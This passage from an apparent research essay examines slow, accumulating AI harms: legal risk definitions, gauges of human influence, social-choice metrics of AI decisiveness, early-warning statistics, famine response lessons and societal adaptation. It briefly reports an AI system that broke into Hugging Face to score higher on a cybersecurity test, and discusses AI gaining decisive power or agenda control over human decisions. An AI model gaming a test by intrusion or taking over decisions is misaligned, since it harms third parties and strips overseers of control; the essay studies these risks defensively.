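Most slow harms would fall outside the definition even if their losses were added up. At the rate in the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI would find growths in about 60,000 fewer patients per million. These losses would not count because no model would have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. A loss of political influence, however large, involves no injury or property damage. Both definitions also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so they would not cover a government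 that legally replaced its officials and police with AI.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that California's legislators chose to target catastrophic risk over more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. They had reasons to define the risk narrowly. A developer can report that its model broke out of a test environment, but it can't see how the model has affected skills in every profession that uses it. A duty to report "gradual harm to society" would produce either no reports or a large number of vague ones.

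The definition of catastrophic risk may be hard to revise, though. California's Department of Technology must review parts of the law every year and recommend changes, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. New York's law leaves more room because its new office must publish an annual report, starting in 2028, that includes any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any updates it recommends to the law. The office could use that report to cover slow harms without waiting for a new statute.

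Researchers will get little from either system as it stands. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, while the reports behind it are exempt from public-records law. It would be more useful to require large developers to publish a few rates at regular intervals, using the same method each time. For example, Anthropic's figure for conversations that could severely distort a user's view of reality would be much more informative as a quarterly series.

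### Gauges of human influence

Incident records can't detect gradual disempowerment, because every step may be legal, deliberate and popular. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. For politics, they list the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services.

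Some of these measures would be easy to start tracking but hard to interpret. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for more than a century, so a fall to 40% would be a clear sign of change. But the fall might come late if employment holds up for years and then drops suddenly, as it can in the *Organizing Intelligence* model. Tax codes were already incomprehensible before anyone used AI to write them, so an incomprehensible tax code would not by itself be evidence of AI's influence. And careful researchers could disagree about who created a chapter that a novelist drafted with a chatbot and then half rewrote.

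Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. For example, nobody knows what share of corporate decisions AI could make before people lost control of the economy, or whether such a share exists. They list the location of these thresholds as an open research question, along with how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement. For now, the indicators can show the direction and speed of change, but not how close a threshold is.

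### Who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux, a mathematician and a policy researcher at RAND, offer a more exact way to measure influence, at least in groups that make decisions together. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences. A set of members is a decisive coalition if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

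Take a licensing board on which five people vote by majority. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Now let AI join the board or replace its members:

| Members of the board | Number of minimal coalitions | Size of each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after the board abolishes two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
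| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table shows why one metric would not be enough. When the board abolishes two seats because software now does the work, two people can decide what used to take three. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. In what they call AI enfranchisement, AI systems take the vacant seats instead. The number and size of the coalitions are then the same as on the original board, and only their membership differs. The third AI seat matters most, because from then on the AI systems can outvote the people, who need at least one AI vote to win.

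Even the board with two AI systems may be worse than it looks. If both run on the same model, they will usually vote together, so any one person who sides with them wins, and people who disagree with them can win only by voting unanimously.

The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but chooses what the voters see. Suppose all five members are human and an AI system picks three of 40 applicants for them to consider. A table of votes would look exactly like the first row. Yet an applicant the AI left out can't get a licence unless the AI changes its selection, so for that choice the AI belongs to every decisive coalition. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle, because people would not know which options were missing. An auditor could check the AI's selection by giving the board a small random sample of the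 37 rejected applications and counting how many it would have approved.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition might be one AI system or a few people who own the AI, which Davidson considers more likely. Taken literally, the description also fits a jury that must be unanimous, since its only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors. So the end state is a useful warning only if we also know how large the coalition is and who belongs to it.

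Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not be able to leave the end state. The AI systems in charge would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and costly. These reasons are plausible, though the mathematics does not prove them.

The approach works best where written rules say who decides, as in company boards, courts, agencies and military command. No such rules govern which films get made, so researchers would have to infer who was decisive by checking whose change of mind altered the result. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields. These would be easy to check, but an agency could evade them almost as easily by keeping a human in the required seat and expecting that person to approve whatever the AI recommended.

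### Checking whether people still check

Boudreaux suggests detecting when people merely approve an AI's recommendations by tracking trends such as how often they override them, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model affects human decision-making in the settings where people use it.

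The override rate needs careful interpretation because a fall can mean either that the AI has improved or that officials are catching a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in 10% of cases and officials catch 80% of its errors, so they override it in 8% of cases. Five years later, the override rate is 1.6%. The AI may now err in only 2% of cases, with officials still catching 80% of the errors, or it may still err in 10% of cases, with officials catching only 16%.

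An auditor could separate the two by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the officials notice. Airport security services already test their screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The planted errors would have to be hard to recognise as a test, and nobody should act on them. But the test is cheap and requires no theory of society. It is also relevant to both slow routes, because an office that no longer catches errors is fragile and its staff no longer have much influence.

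### How systems slow down before they tip

None of these gauges shows how close a threshold is. Researchers who study lakes, forests and the climate have a possible answer in critical slowing down, which means that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a threshold. The simplest model of it is

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state of the system, say the health of a profession's skills, and μ stands for the conditions that support it. When μ is positive, the system rests at x = √μ. If a small disturbance y moves it away, so that x = √μ + y, then

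dy/dt = −2√μ × y − y² ≈ −2√μ × y

The disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√μ. As conditions worsen and μ falls towards zero, recovery slows, and at μ = 0 it stops. When μ is below zero, there is no resting state, and x falls without limit.

Random shocks constantly hit real systems. When recovery is slow, the effect of each shock lasts longer, so today's value resembles yesterday's more closely. Autocorrelation measures this resemblance. It is 0 when successive values are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly, and at an interval of one unit of time it equals e^(−2√μ). The effects of new shocks also add to those of earlier shocks that haven't yet faded, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/(4√μ).

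| μ | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation after one unit of time | Variance, compared with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 10 |

These figures ignore the small y² term, so they become less accurate close to the threshold. The method is appealing because an observer doesn't need to know μ or the equation. Rising autocorrelation and variance in the data would be enough to suspect that a threshold is near.

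An observer can even estimate when the system will reach the threshold. The square of the recovery rate is 4μ, so if μ declines at a constant rate, the square does too. If the square has fallen from 4 to 3 in ten years, it will reach zero in another thirty. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for trusting such forecasts. The pressure on the system must change slowly compared with the system's own recovery, the random shocks must be small, researchers must be able to estimate the recovery rate reliably, and the trend must continue. Even a very good fit to past data does not guarantee that the trend will continue, because a government might reverse the decline in year 15, or a new technology might double its speed.

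### The record so far

In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues brought the idea to a wide audience with *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a *Nature* review that suggested looking for the same generic signals in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. Results since then have been mixed.

Finance is the closest of these to the social effects of AI. In 2016, Guttal and colleagues found no critical slowing down in three American and two European stock indices before major crashes of the past century. The theory requires autocorrelation to rise, and it did not. Variance did rise, but they warned that it could also give false alarms. They concluded that the crashes probably resulted from increasingly large random shocks, which can make a system collapse even if it has not become less stable, rather than from the approach of a threshold.

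Some earlier successes looked better than they were because researchers had tested the signals on systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance and found that these often showed the warning signals too. A run of chance events long enough to make a system collapse looks like slow recovery in the data.

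Suppose that 80% of societies heading for collapse show rising variance, as do 30% of those that are not. Suppose too that 5% of societies are heading for collapse. The chance that a society with rising variance will collapse is then

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 12%

So a signal that appears before most collapses can still be a false alarm seven times out of eight. Ashwin and colleagues add that researchers who choose their data, filters and cut-offs after the event can produce an accurate "warning" of any past collapse, but the same choices then fail to predict the next one.

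A recent test with honey bees avoided part of this trap by including colonies that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five colonies, which eventually collapsed, and beekeepers treated the other five. Bees keep a healthy hive at about 35°C in summer, so temperature should give some indication of a colony's strength.

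Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in surviving colonies. Average temperature was the best predictor, but still a poor one. At the cut-off that worked best for daily averages, it gave an alarm in all five surviving colonies and missed two of the five that collapsed, though alarms in the surviving colonies tended to come later in the season. Ten hives are far too few to settle whether these measures can predict collapse, and temperature is only a rough substitute for the number of bees, which beekeepers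 must estimate by opening the hive at night.

The simulations in the same study are more worrying because they had no such problems. Proverbio and colleagues modelled a colony that did slow down before collapsing. With one year of data, they found no lasting signal that was statistically significant, however often they sampled. With 27 years of data, a signal emerged after about 1,600 days, which is more than four years, but an infested colony can collapse within one or two.

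### Why AI is a hard case

AI's effects on society probably fail to meet most of the conditions these signals need. One condition is a long record, but a quarterly series that began with ChatGPT's release in 2022 would have only about 16 points. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n points is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). With 20 quarterly points in each of two five-year periods, the estimates from the example would be 0.14 ± 0.22 and 0.67 ± 0.17. Even a very large loss of stability would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance after ten years of measurement.

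The noise in social data also changes over time, because elections, recessions and pandemics make the data more variable for reasons unrelated to AI, and their effects last for years. The random variation in the hives was similarly irregular and persistent, which hides the signal and can be mistaken for it.

The most serious problem is speed, because critical slowing down appears when pressure builds slowly and the system recovers quickly. With AI, pressure often builds quickly and recovery is slow. Companies release new models every few months, while a profession that has stopped training beginners needs a decade to replace its experts. When pressure changes that fast, a system can fail simply because it can't keep up, and Ashwin and colleagues treat this as a different kind of tipping from the one their method predicts. Gradual disempowerment might also involve no abrupt change. If people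 lose influence smoothly, there is no reason to expect critical slowing down before the point of no return.

Cascades make early warning harder on Kasirzadeh's route. Ashwin and colleagues modelled a slow system whose collapse puts pressure on a faster one. A signal could give good warning for the slow system, but for the fast one it typically came only once the first collapse was under way. For example, job losses might undermine household finances over 20 years, and mass defaults might then bring down banks within weeks. Economists might see the collapse in household finances coming long in advance and still have little warning of the bank failures.

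### Many places at once

Researchers who don't have time to collect a long series of measurements could instead compare many places at the same moment. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) analyses this approach for networks whose parts influence one another. Random differences between the parts usually grow as a network nears a threshold, so a snapshot of hundreds of hospitals might replace decades of data on one.

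Permanent differences between hospitals can hide a warning. Masuda proves that the variance across a network is the sum of one part due to permanent differences and another due to fluctuations, and only the second gives a warning. Suppose three hospitals normally cancel 10, 20 and 30 operations a week, and this week they cancel 12, 19 and 32. The variance is 103, nearly all of it from permanent differences. If the fluctuations later triple in size, the hospitals cancel 16, 17 and 36, and the variance rises only to 127. But if researchers first subtract each hospital's normal level, the variance rises ninefold, from 3 to 27.

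That remedy requires a baseline from a time when the threshold was still distant. It works for variance but not for several other common indicators, which can rise or fall depending on the network. It also misses disturbances that move every part of the network equally, because they add nothing to the differences between parts. This matters for AI because if most hospitals relied on the same few models and grew fragile together, the snapshot could show no sign of it.

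Critical slowing down still looks promising for systems that produce thousands of readings a day and recover from disturbances in seconds or minutes, such as electricity grids, trading systems and simulated markets full of AI agents. Researchers can disturb a simulated market, time its recovery and repeat the experiment until they know how often the signal is wrong. A warning that proved reliable there might be worth installing in the real system, though it would not show whether civilisation as a whole was approaching a threshold.

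### Is accumulation too complex to track?

A sceptic could conclude that accumulative risk is impossible to track. There are too many harms and too many links between them, nobody knows where the thresholds are, and the generic signals meant to work without that knowledge can't reliably distinguish between even ten beehives. Researchers might then do better to focus on a single AI system, which they can at least study in a laboratory.

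The sceptic is right that no existing method could predict that society is ten years from a threshold. A single index of "accumulated AI risk" would be misleading even as a description, because faster software repairs could offset a decline in human skills and leave the index flat. In a model described by MIT, very accurate AI discourages people from learning for themselves, and the stock of shared knowledge can eventually fall past a critical level. An index that treated accuracy as a benefit would show improvement until that point.

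But people have often tracked things they could not forecast. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets gave the US Congress its first official estimates of national income. The depression was then more than four years old, and the government had been fighting it without knowing how far output had fallen. Such figures have never made recessions easy to predict, but governments can use them to tell when they are in one, and economists needed them before they could test any theory of what causes a slump.

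An equivalent for AI could be quite small. Researchers could follow several hundred hospitals, tax offices, schools and software teams, and record the same few figures every quarter: the share of planted errors that staff catch, the share of decisions that no person examined, the number of beginners hired, and the time taken to recover from ordinary failures. None of these requires a model of society. Because the records would cover the same organisations over time, they would also help to show whether one harm makes the next more likely, which present evidence cannot show.

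Christiano's worry about police forces that reduce reported crime instead of actual crime also applies here. Once a hospital's funding depends on its error-catching score, its managers will find ways to raise the score without catching more errors. Outside auditors could run the tests without notice and change them regularly, which would slow the score's loss of reliability but not prevent it.

Even an imperfect series of measurements would be worth starting soon, because statisticians can reanalyse old data with better methods but can't collect some of it later. For example, each year, as more people rely on AI, it becomes harder to establish how well doctors, clerks and pupils managed without it.

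## How much is an early warning worth?

An early warning is worth only as much as the action it leads to. If auditors find that a hospital's doctors can no longer spot growths without AI, patients benefit only once the hospital retrains the doctors or changes how they use the AI.

### Four chances multiplied together

A rough way to value a warning is to estimate how much risk it removes:

risk averted = chance of a real threshold × chance of detecting it in time × chance that people act × share of the loss that action prevents

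Take some invented numbers. There is a 10% chance that society is nearing a threshold in some area, and a 70% chance that a detector would notice in time. People with the power to respond do so half the time, and their response prevents 40% of the loss. Then

0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. Each of the improvements below changes one number and leaves the others alone.

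| Improvement | Risk averted |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 points |
| The detector never misses | 2.0 points |
| The chance of acting rises to 75% | 2.1 points |
| Action prevents 60% of the loss | 2.1 points |

Even a perfect detector would help less than raising the chance of acting to 75%. The numbers are multiplied together, so improving any of them by the same proportion helps equally, but a detector that already works 70% of the time has the least room to improve.

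For most slow harms, though, a 70% chance of detection is optimistic. Nobody regularly measures how much influence people have over institutions, so the chance of detecting a threshold there might be 10%. The risk averted would then be 0.2 points, and a detector good enough to raise that chance to 70% would avert seven times as much. The response can also be too weak to prevent much of the loss, as with gradual disempowerment, which nobody yet has a plausible plan to stop. If the best available response would prevent only 5% of the loss, then even if we were certain to detect the problem and act on it, we would avert only 0.5 points.

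The numbers also depend on one another. A warning ten years ahead might leave time to prevent 70% of the loss but persuade people to act only 20% of the time, which would avert about 1.0 point. A warning three months ahead might persuade people to act 90% of the time but leave time to prevent only 5% of the loss, which would avert 0.3 points. The most useful warning may come in between, when the evidence is good enough to persuade people and there is still time to use it.

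### False alarms and the cost of acting

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose this one gives an alarm in 20% of the cases where no threshold is near. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%

An official who dismissed every alarm would be right 72% of the time. But dismissing them could still be a bad policy, because being wrong may cost far more than acting unnecessarily. If a response prevents 40% of the loss when the threshold is real, then acting on an alarm prevents 0.28 × 0.40, or 11.2%, of the loss on average. When there is no alarm, the chance of a real threshold is 4%, and acting prevents 1.6% on average. The right choice depends on what the response costs:

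| Cost of the response, as a share of the loss | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | Act now, without waiting for an alarm |
| Between 1.6% and 11.2% | Act if there is an alarm |
| Above 11.2% | Don't act on one alarm |

The detector is useful only for responses in the middle row, since it changes nothing in the other two. Having a hospital's doctors work without AI one day a month probably belongs in the top row. Removing AI from every hospital probably belongs in the bottom row, because doctors would miss many diagnoses.

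Drastic responses to an existential threat can carry existential risks of their own, so not every response necessarily belongs in the top row, even though any ordinary downside is tiny compared with the catastrophe. For example, a government that took emergency control of all AI might never give it up. If taking control added 2 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny, it would be worth doing after an alarm, when it removes 11.2 points of risk, but not before, when it removes 1.6.

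It makes sense to start with cheap, reversible responses because they allow time to learn more. If a second detector with the same error rates also gave an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance of a real threshold would rise from 28% to 58%, and costlier measures would be easier to justify. In *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House recommends a similar sequence for famines. He suggests beginning with "no-regret" options, which are worth having whether or not the crisis comes, and adding larger measures as uncertainty falls. One early measure is to buy livestock from herders while the animals are still healthy, which gives the herders money to support the rest of their herd. An analysis he cites from southern Ethiopia put the benefits at 41 times the cost. At that ratio, the purchases would pay for themselves even if only one alarm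 in 41 were real, although Bailey warns that there are few such studies.

Less disruptive responses also help to preserve trust, because people forgive a false alarm more easily if it led to an afternoon of retraining than if it closed their department. A detector with a 20% chance of a false alarm each year has an 89% chance of giving at least one in a decade when no threshold is near. If every false alarm made people a fifth less likely to act on the next warning, three of them would cut the chance of acting from 50% to about 26%, and the value of the warning would fall by nearly half.

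### Do people notice slow change?

People are more likely to act if they can see that something is wrong. Some of the best evidence for this comes from research on how people talk about the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The study counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week, and compared temperatures with 1980s temperatures for the same place and time of year.

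People posted more about the weather when it was unusual, but after about five years of repeated exposure, an unusually cold spell in a cold season no longer drew extra comment. Extra comment about unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though that estimate was less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years before, with the most recent of those years counting most.

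People had stopped commenting on the weather, but not because they had adapted to it. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

A shifting idea of normal can hide a decline of any size. In the earlier example, a society's tolerance for shocks falls by 0.1 a year. Anyone who compares the present with five years earlier sees a drop of 0.5, both in year 10 and in year 30, when the total drop is 3.0. Measurements of AI's effects therefore need a fixed baseline, and reports should show the change since that baseline as well as the change since last year.

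The weather study has limits as a guide to AI. It covers average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues note that people may be slower to get used to storms and floods. It also measures what people talk about on social media, and governments can act on things that nobody mentions there. Finally, people can feel heat, whereas the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice that they had.

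How researchers present a slow change also affects how serious it looks. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 Americans about an invented town where people skated on a lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year. Both graphs had equally strong trends, but people who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. This difference is small to medium (0.40 standard deviations), and it appeared again with data from five real lakes and in another experiment in which the temperature graph included a trend line.

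Part of the reason seems to be an illusion. In another experiment, 73% of people who saw lake data thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither graph contained one. A frozen lake may also mean more to people than a number of degrees.

Liu, Snell and colleagues conclude that communicators should define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. A hospital using AI, for example, could report each quarter whether its staff had caught at least 80% of planted errors, alongside the exact percentage. This might get more attention than a slowly falling curve, but the experiments measured only people's opinions after a two-minute survey and didn't require them to give anything up. A warning that relies on an illusion of sudden change could also lose people's trust once they looked at the full data. Showing both the threshold result and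 the exact figures, as the researchers recommend, reduces that danger.

### Somalia, 2010 to 2011

Sometimes the warning is clear, the right people receive it, and they still do too little. On 20 July 2011 the United Nations declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia. Two monitoring bodies, FEWS NET and FSNAU, had been warning of a crisis for 11 months. Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) reports that they issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) adds that a warning in March 2011 specifically mentioned famine.

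Donors hardly responded until the famine declaration. They had given $309 million by 20 July and $625 million a month later, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. About 258,000 people died, according to ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*. In the calculation's terms, the chance of detection was close to 100%, so better forecasts could have added almost nothing.

Bailey interviewed staff at donors, aid agencies and monitoring bodies to find out why. An official who releases money for a crisis that never arrives has visibly wasted taxpayers' funds and may damage their career, while one who waits for certainty is unlikely to be penalised, even if by then it is too late to prevent the crisis. Officials get little credit for preventing a famine, because it is hard to prove that the danger was not exaggerated. Each donor could also hope that another would pay first.

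Politics mattered even more. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the affected areas and had banned most large aid organisations, while Western donors feared that it would seize their aid. So the donors understood the warning but put keeping aid from al Shabaab ahead of acting on it. Somalia was an extreme case, but Bailey found similar delays in Kenya and Ethiopia during the same drought, and in Niger in 2005.

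The next year, donors responded much faster to a food crisis in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Bailey suspects that their wish to show they had learned from Somalia mattered at least as much as the new warnings. FEWS NET thought the Sahel was in less danger than parts of the Horn of Africa, and some aid workers complained that money and attention had gone to the wrong place. The lesson also did not last. Oxfam and Save the Children's *Dangerous Delay 2* later concluded that the world was again responding too late to drought in the Horn of Africa.

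The incentives could be worse for slow harms from AI. Famine has an agreed definition, and the declaration finally released the money, but nobody will declare that a country's tax officials have lost the ability to work without AI. A manager who pays for retraining out of this year's budget may leave before any benefit appears.

### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic recently showed that a leading AI company can slow down without waiting for a disaster. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.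 Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

OpenAI's pause earlier in the year is more typical of how organisations respond to danger. An AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

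Anthropic's delay may have gained very little time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because the company's other research continues during the delay.

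Gaining time was only part of the delay's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. If the company does little with the time, a six-month delay would not have helped either. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it is doing. One reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

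The delay is also weak evidence about slow harms. Anthropic was worried about theft and misalignment, and it could act alone because it controlled the model. No single company could restore a whole profession's skills by delaying its next model. But the same kind of decision can be applied to slow harms. Anthropic compared its precautions with a standard, found that they fell short, and waited. A hospital could likewise refuse to expand its use of AI until enough of its doctors passed a test without AI.

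In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Another commitment in Amodei's essay comes closer to that kind of pacing. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, whether or not anyone has judged the model dangerous.

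Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, repeated throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the same policy would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent support. Both estimates suggest that repeated short waits could gain more time than a single longer one. Lifland also thinks the practice would be useful, since a company that has waited 14 days several times will know better how to wait 90.

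### Can people agree in advance how to respond to a slow harm?

Agreeing on a response beforehand means nobody has to win the argument for it again when the warning comes. Bailey writes that an automatic trigger could protect decisions about famine from politics and from officials' fear of blame. Ethiopia did something like this. Its safety-net programme already gave food or cash to about 7.6 million people, and had a reserve fund and further emergency finance ready for bad years. In 2011 the government and donors used the emergency finance to help 9.6 million people, most of whom already belonged to the programme. One evaluation found that this played a significant role in preventing starvation. Ethiopia also had a stronger government and better relations with donors than Somalia did, so the plan does not explain the whole result.

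Automatic responses must be chosen before the crisis, when nobody can know which response would be best. Donors also dislike promising large sums for unspecified work. Bailey therefore expects realistic triggers to be modest. A first warning might release a little money for a rapid assessment, and the people who carry it out would then set the conditions for larger steps.

A slow harm has no obvious moment to act, so people would have to create one. They could choose an action level, meaning a measured value at which an agreed response begins. It doesn't have to match the true threshold, which nobody knows. Speed limits are useful even though no particular speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving. People could also set a date. For example, a tax office's permission to let AI make decisions without human review could expire every three years unless an independent audit showed that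 its staff could still do the work. If nobody acted, the office would return to the more cautious practice of human review, unlike in Somalia, where inaction led to famine.

Both options would suit the loss of skills, because researchers can measure performance and hospitals or tax offices know roughly how to respond. They would work less well against gradual disempowerment. The agreed response would often be to give power back to people, and whoever had gained that power would have a reason to repeal the agreement first. Because of competition, agreements would also have to cover whole industries, and governments would have to make them early, while voters and workers could still defend them.

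### Research on responses

A research programme on early warning would spend part of its money on how to respond to a warning. It could begin with plans that list, for each possible measure, who would carry it out, what it would cost and how long it would take. Bailey recommends planning this way for famines, with a calendar showing which measures agencies can still deliver in time. If a profession needs ten years to train new experts, a warning five years ahead comes too late to train them, but it might leave time to bring retired experts back.

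Researchers can test decision rules before anyone relies on them. Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors each quarter, its staff normally catch 85%, and it acts if they catch fewer than 80%. Chance alone will take the catch rate below 80% in about one quarter in 15, so the hospital has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. If it acts only after two low quarters in a row, that chance falls to about 8%. If the staff lose skill and catch only 70% of errors, the hospital still has a 97% chance of acting after two quarters. The stricter rule delays action by three months, which matters little for a skill that takes years to lose.

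Researchers could test whether people would follow such a rule by recruiting several hundred hospitals or tax offices and randomly choosing half to agree on a response in advance. Both groups would then receive the same realistic warning as a drill, and the researchers would record how many acted, how quickly, and what reasons the others gave. People may behave better in a drill than when money is at stake, so the response should disrupt their work, for example by requiring a day without AI.

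AI companies and regulators should also keep better records of real warnings. One aid worker told Bailey that agencies left no paper trail, so nobody could tell afterwards whether anyone had decided to ignore the warnings or had never made a decision. Companies and regulators could log who received each warning, what they did and why. After some years, researchers could use these logs to estimate how often people act on such warnings, which for now is a guess.

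## What can research on resilience achieve?

Resilience, unlike early warning, can help with problems that nobody foresees. For example, a port whose staff can still direct ships by radio will keep working through a software failure that no one predicted. This makes resilience attractive to anyone who thinks AI risk accumulates. But researchers have tested few of the measures that might increase resilience, and some of those measures could protect the wrong things.

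### Five steps from a capability to its damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps by which an AI system comes to cause damage. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has a wider impact. Most work on the dangers of advanced AI deals with development and diffusion, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and changes the later steps.

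Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails meant to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, the company might keep its staff's contact details private, and the police might make punishment more likely. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few of them open secret files. Remedy reduces the damage after a theft. If the company has planted false designs among the real ones, a foreign government that buys the files won't know which to trust.

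Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation partly because capabilities become harder to control as they get cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Restrictions also hinder beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to terrorists, but also to vaccine researchers. Climate policy already combines the two approaches. Governments try to cut emissions, but the OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to the warming that happens anyway.

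Some adaptation happens without planning, though often slowly. British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and governments took decades to act against smoking after people understood its dangers. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means noticing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, checking the result and starting again. The broader sense also covers withstanding a shock and recovering from it. Some accumulating harms may damage the capacity to adapt. Mass unemployment, for example, could make a country so unstable that its government could no longer pass measures that would have been easy to pass at the start.

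### When people hand decisions to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* includes an example close to gradual disempowerment, in which nobody intends any harm. AI seems cheaper or better than people at making decisions, so companies let it replace board members, governments let it make policy, and armies let it command. As its work becomes harder for people to check, they rely on other AI systems to audit it. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale that people cannot effectively oversee. AI might make better decisions than people on average and still make some much worse mistakes. If its goals conflicted with what people want, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

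Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures at each point but do not claim that these would work. Each measure needs something that the loss of control might take away:

| Type of adaptation | Suggested measures | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, as regulators do with new medicines | Regulators who can hold out against pressure to automate |
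| Defence | Require human oversight, audit decisions, protect whistleblowers | People who can still judge the decisions |
| Remedy | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, share reports of incidents | An agency that can act without AI, and people ready to take over |

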